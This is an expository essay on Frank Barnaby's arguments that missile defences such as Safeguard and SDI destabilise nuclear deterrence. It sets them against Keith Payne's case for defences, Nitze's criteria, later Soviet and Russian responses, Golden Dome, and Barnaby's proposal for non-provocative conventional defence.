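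In 1969 the Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow, and the United States planned to protect some of its missile silos with Safeguard. Barnaby judged such systems by their effect on retaliation. He described deterrence as holding each side's cities hostage, so weapons that can destroy the enemy's missiles are in a sense more dangerous than weapons aimed at cities. By the same logic, protecting missiles is stabilising if it works, because the missiles survive to retaliate, but protecting people is destabilising to the extent that it weakens the other side's retaliation. Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance* said this reasoning seemed "perverse and paradoxical" but described it as the central assumption behind decades of efforts to prevent nuclear war.

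Barnaby thought the missile defences of 1969 would destabilise deterrence even though he did not expect them to work. Nobody had fully tested their components under operational conditions, and an attacker could defeat them with dummy missiles. Deterrence works best when each government knows roughly what the other's forces can do, and an untested shield makes that hard to judge. One government might wrongly believe that it could achieve a dominant position, and compete for it.

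The most serious development Barnaby could foresee was an effective shield combined with accurate MIRVs, which are several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. The warheads could destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, and the shield could stop many of the rest. Barnaby wrote that one superpower might at some stage see an advantage in striking first. He thought it more likely that both superpowers would acquire the shield and the MIRVs without using them, and that neither would then dare to disarm.

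Accurate warheads still worried Barnaby in the 1980s. MacKenzie, in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, quotes him as writing that the superpowers were moving from deterrence towards plans for fighting a nuclear war because "military scientists have produced more precise weapons". MacKenzie called this argument technological determinism, the view that technology drives policy.

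### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows why a shield might tempt its owner to attack. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from Barnaby or any study of real forces.

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 warheads, and a full first strike destroys 80 percent of the other side's force before it can launch. If neither has a shield and B strikes first, 1,000 warheads hit A. If A strikes first, B has 200 left, and all of them hit A. A suffers less by striking first, but 200 nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, so its leaders have a strong reason to avoid war.

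If A now has a shield that stops 90 percent of the warheads B fires, 100 get through in a full attack by B. If A strikes first, B fires its 200 surviving warheads and only 20 get through. Striking first cuts the damage by four-fifths, as it did without the shield, but a desperate government might accept 20 explosions when it would never accept 200.

B's leaders can make the same calculation. If they wait, they may be able to land only 20 warheads, whereas firing first would land 100. They therefore have a reason to launch early, and A, knowing this, has a reason to launch even earlier. War would still be unattractive in peacetime, because A could fire its own warheads back at B. The danger is to crisis stability, because it arises when both governments already think war is coming.

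### The case for defences

Supporters of SDI rejected the idea that vulnerability kept the peace. Keith Payne, vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argued against this idea in *The Deterrence Requirement for Defense* (1986), an article in the Reagan Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative I (2 of 8)* folder. He complained that strategists reasoned about an abstract "country A" and "country B", as the example above does, whereas the real United States had promised to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, to stop a Soviet invasion of its allies. Payne argued that no president could rationally carry out this threat if it might lead to 160 million American casualties, so the United States had to be able to limit the damage to itself to make the threat believable.

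Payne admitted that a defence good enough to protect cities might not be ready for several decades, "if ever". But he thought limited defences would help sooner by protecting American missiles and the communications needed to command them. Soviet planners could then no longer count on a quick and decisive victory. Payne thought they feared a long war because their own revolution had come out of one. He also acknowledged that nobody could establish scientifically how deterrence worked, so he could not be certain that his version would work better.

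Other supporters made a narrower claim. According to a review in Chronicles, Lord Chalfont argued in his book that SDI was never meant to be leakproof and had to destroy only enough Soviet missiles to prevent a first strike from eliminating America's land-based ones. According to Peace Magazine's *President Reagan's 'Star Wars' Plan Is No Mere Bargaining Chip*, Fred Iklé, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told the Senate that at least the first phase would defend missile bases, not population centres.

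The example also shows the effect they had in mind if B has the same shield as A. Only 100 of A's 1,000 warheads now get through, and if 1,000 would have destroyed 80 percent of B's force, 100 destroy 8 percent. B keeps 920 warheads and lands 92 of them. Striking first reduces the number of warheads that hit A only from 100 to 92, which gives A little reason to start a nuclear war.

This reassuring result assumes that each shield stops the same fraction of a small attack as of a large one. John Pike, a critic of SDI, disputed this in a 1986 discussion, saying that "a leaking umbrella is more effective against a drizzle than a downpour". If each shield can instead stop at most 900 warheads, a full attack still lands 100. But if A strikes first and B fires its 920 survivors, A's shield stops 900 and only 20 land. So there is again a temptation to strike first, although both sides have identical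 defences.

The result also assumes that the shields survive. If the attacker can disable the other side's satellites before firing its missiles, the country that waits has no shield and takes all 1,000 warheads, while the country that strikes first takes 20.

| Situation | Warheads landing on A if B strikes first | Warheads landing on A if A strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No shields | 1,000 | 200 |
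| Only A has a shield that stops 90% | 100 | 20 |
| Both have shields that stop 90% | 100 | 92 |
| Both have shields that stop up to 900 warheads | 100 | 20 |
| Both have shields that stop 90%, but the attacker disables the other's first | 1,000 | 20 |

The table leaves out much that would matter in a war, including submarines, which are hard to find and can retaliate even after every silo is lost. It also assumes that damage to missile forces rises in step with the number of warheads that arrive. Still, it shows where Payne and his critics disagreed, since his case for partial defences needs something like the third row and they expected one of the others.

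Barnaby had already conceded part of Payne's case in 1969, when he wrote that protecting retaliatory forces would be stabilising if it worked. He still opposed Safeguard because he expected it to fail and to make the Soviet Union build more missiles. SDI added another difficulty, because a boost-phase weapon destroys a missile before its warheads separate and so cannot defend silos without also defending cities.

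Payne's argument about allies would also have alarmed Moscow. If a shield made it rational for the United States to use nuclear weapons first to defend Europe, it might make a first strike more rational in other circumstances too. A contemporary article digitised by the Reagan Library (2025) reports that Soviet leaders described SDI as part of an American plan for pre-emptive attack. Its author thought some of this propaganda was contrived, but that the Soviets very probably did feel threatened. Some Americans had the same suspicion about Soviet missile defences.

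The dispute continued after SDI ended. In an essay for the programme's fortieth anniversary, the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) said the early opposition to SDI was wrong and blamed it on a "balance of terror" doctrine that treated almost any missile defence as an invitation to attack.

### Nitze's criteria

In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's chief arms control negotiator, gave the administration three conditions for deploying a shield: it had to work, be able to survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin". The last condition meant that improving the defence had to cost less than countering the improvement. A 1987 newspaper article, *Whatever happened to 'star wars'?*, gave the example of a $20 billion weapon that would fail this condition because the Soviet Union could counter it for $4 billion. Analysts in the 1960s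 had estimated a much worse ratio for earlier systems, with the United States needing to spend $20 to offset each dollar the Soviet Union spent on new missiles. Congress later wrote Nitze's criteria into law.

Nitze's second condition rules out the fragile shields in the last row of the table, and his third is meant to prevent an arms race. But a shield could meet all three conditions and still belong to only one country, as in the second row. Nitze hoped to avoid this through a transition agreed by the superpowers, beginning perhaps ten years later and ending with the abolition of nuclear weapons.

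Barnaby had examined a similar proposal in 1969 and attributed it to a "serious school of thought". He objected that the transition would be very unstable, with nuclear war much more likely than under the existing balance. It would also require more trust than he expected to see. If the superpowers did trust each other that much, he added, they could negotiate disarmament without building shields.

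### Would a shield have started an arms race?

Barnaby argued that a shield would fuel an arms race more through governments' caution than through their aggression. A government facing a shield tends to overestimate it and build more missiles than it needs, while the shield's owner tends to underestimate it and make it larger than necessary. Each government also prepares for what the other could build with maximum effort, rather than for what it has built. As historical evidence, Barnaby cited the United States' development of MIRVs in response to the threat of a Soviet missile defence.

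In the worked example, B could land 200 warheads after A's first strike if A had no shield. To land as many through A's shield, B would need to start with 10,000 warheads, because a fifth would survive the strike and a tenth of those would get through. This assumes that A could still destroy 80 percent of the larger force.

Buying ten times as many warheads would be an expensive way to restore deterrence, and both sides had other options. Iklé expected SDI to push the Soviet Union towards bombers, cruise missiles and submarines. American weapons designers considered what their own country would do if the Soviet Union built a shield too. In a press interview also held by the Reagan Library (2025), Robert Perret, who headed systems analysis at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, said that defences might make missiles less accurate and that the remedy was more powerful warheads.

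The Soviet Union responded to SDI by concentrating on advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons that could counter a shield, rather than with a simple build-up. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, found from Soviet documents that Moscow quickly identified ways to avoid a technological race with the United States. SDI did not discourage Soviet investment in ballistic missiles, and it made arms control negotiations harder.

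The superpowers nevertheless negotiated arms reductions while SDI was still running. *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions* (von Hippel, 2017) describes how the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov urged Soviet leaders to stop linking missile cuts to SDI. Sakharov thought the shield impractical and did not want it to prevent deep reductions by both countries. The Soviet leadership was receptive, and the two countries signed treaties abolishing their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and reducing their long-range forces in 1991.

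This record supports Barnaby's prediction that a shield would provoke countermeasures, but not the endless growth in numbers that his reasoning suggested. The test is imperfect because the United States never deployed the shield, and Soviet leaders had time to learn how far off it was. The Chronicles reviewer took Mikhail Gorbachev's determination to restrict SDI at the 1986 Reykjavik summit as confirmation that it would work, but by Barnaby's reasoning, a shield that only might work would have caused the same alarm.

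The argument returned with Golden Dome, the partly space-based missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025. That May, Russia and China said in a joint statement that the plan was deeply destabilising and ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Later that month the Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling the project a sovereign matter for the United States. In September Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He warned that deploying interceptors in space could undo the offer.

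These statements closely match Barnaby's reasoning, but they are weak evidence that Golden Dome has caused an arms race. Both governments would have reasons to criticise an American shield whatever they privately thought of it, and both were already developing their forces. China's arsenal had been growing for years, and in 2018 Putin had unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater nuclear drone, which he said were a response to American missile defences. If he meant it, that is better evidence for Barnaby's view, because the United States had by then left the ABM Treaty and deployed interceptors, though far fewer than were planned under SDI.

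### If the shield fired by mistake

The worked example assumes that each side knows what the other is doing, which might not be true if a shield activated by mistake. A country planning a first strike would want its shield ready to meet the retaliation, so if A's shield suddenly opened fire, B might conclude that A's missiles were about to follow. B's leaders would then have to decide whether to launch while they could still land 100 warheads, or wait and risk landing only 20.

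Barnaby made part of this connection in 1969. He pointed out that a missile defence would have to stay on full alert constantly because warnings would be so short. He thought a nuclear accident involving the system was probably more likely than the events it was supposed to insure against, such as another country firing a missile by mistake. The interceptors of 1969 carried nuclear warheads, so an accident could be disastrous in itself, but most of SDI's proposed weapons were non-nuclear, and the danger lay mainly in how the other side would interpret their use. Barnaby did not make that second link in 1969, and his accessible writings on SDI don't make it either.

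Another critic, the peace researcher Dietrich Fischer, told Spencer and Johansen (1985), in *Nonprovocative Defence*, that the American warning system had generated as many as 3,804 false warnings of Soviet attack. People had recognised every one as false in time. The Peace Magazine article *Star Wars: Accidental War by Computer* described a cluster of alarming reports that reached Washington during the Suez crisis of 1956, including 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. An American general reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. All the reports were mistaken or had innocent explanations, and the writer asked what would have happened if computers had been making the decisions.

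The comparison is not exact, because a computer that authorises interceptors is not launching a nuclear attack, and people in Moscow would still have to decide how to respond. But they would have only minutes to distinguish a malfunction from a war.

### Barnaby's alternative

Barnaby criticised SDI for upsetting deterrence, but he did not want to rely on nuclear threats indefinitely. In the chapter *Non-Nuclear, Non-Provocative Defence for Europe*, Barnaby and Boeker (1988) started from the same weakness in NATO's strategy as Payne. NATO's supreme commander had said that a conventional attack would force the alliance to escalate to nuclear weapons fairly quickly. Barnaby and Boeker argued that using them on West German soil would kill so many civilians that the threat was not credible. Payne's solution was a shield that would make the nuclear threat believable, but Barnaby wanted to remove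 the need for it by making conventional defences strong enough.

Anders Boserup, who co-edited the 1970 missile defence volume with Barnaby, explained to Spencer and Johansen how such a defence could work. Infantry would hide throughout the country, leaving no large bases for the enemy to destroy in a surprise attack. The army would have no armoured forces able to invade, so the other side would have little reason to panic and strike early. The costs also looked favourable. Fischer pointed out that in the Falklands War an Exocet missile costing about $250,000 had hit a British ship that he believed cost $50 million. At those prices, defending against a ship or a tank could easily pass Nitze's cost test, even if defending against nuclear missiles could not.

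The main objection was that scattered soldiers might not stop an enemy who concentrated tanks in one place. Boserup acknowledged this and proposed spreading missiles with a range of about 100 kilometres across the country, so that defenders could concentrate their fire without moving their troops. The missiles would have to find armoured vehicles and aircraft by themselves, almost as accurately as weapons fired within sight of their targets. Such weapons were only beginning to appear. Boserup said that no country yet relied on the strategy, although Yugoslavia had elements of it.

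Barnaby took the objection seriously enough to publish an exchange about it, *Dialogue on the Military Effectiveness of Non-provocative Defence* (Barnaby and ter Borg, 1986). Armies could test these missiles far more thoroughly than anyone could test a shield in space, but an invader would still try to jam or deceive the missiles. If that worked, an army without armoured forces would have great difficulty retaking lost ground.
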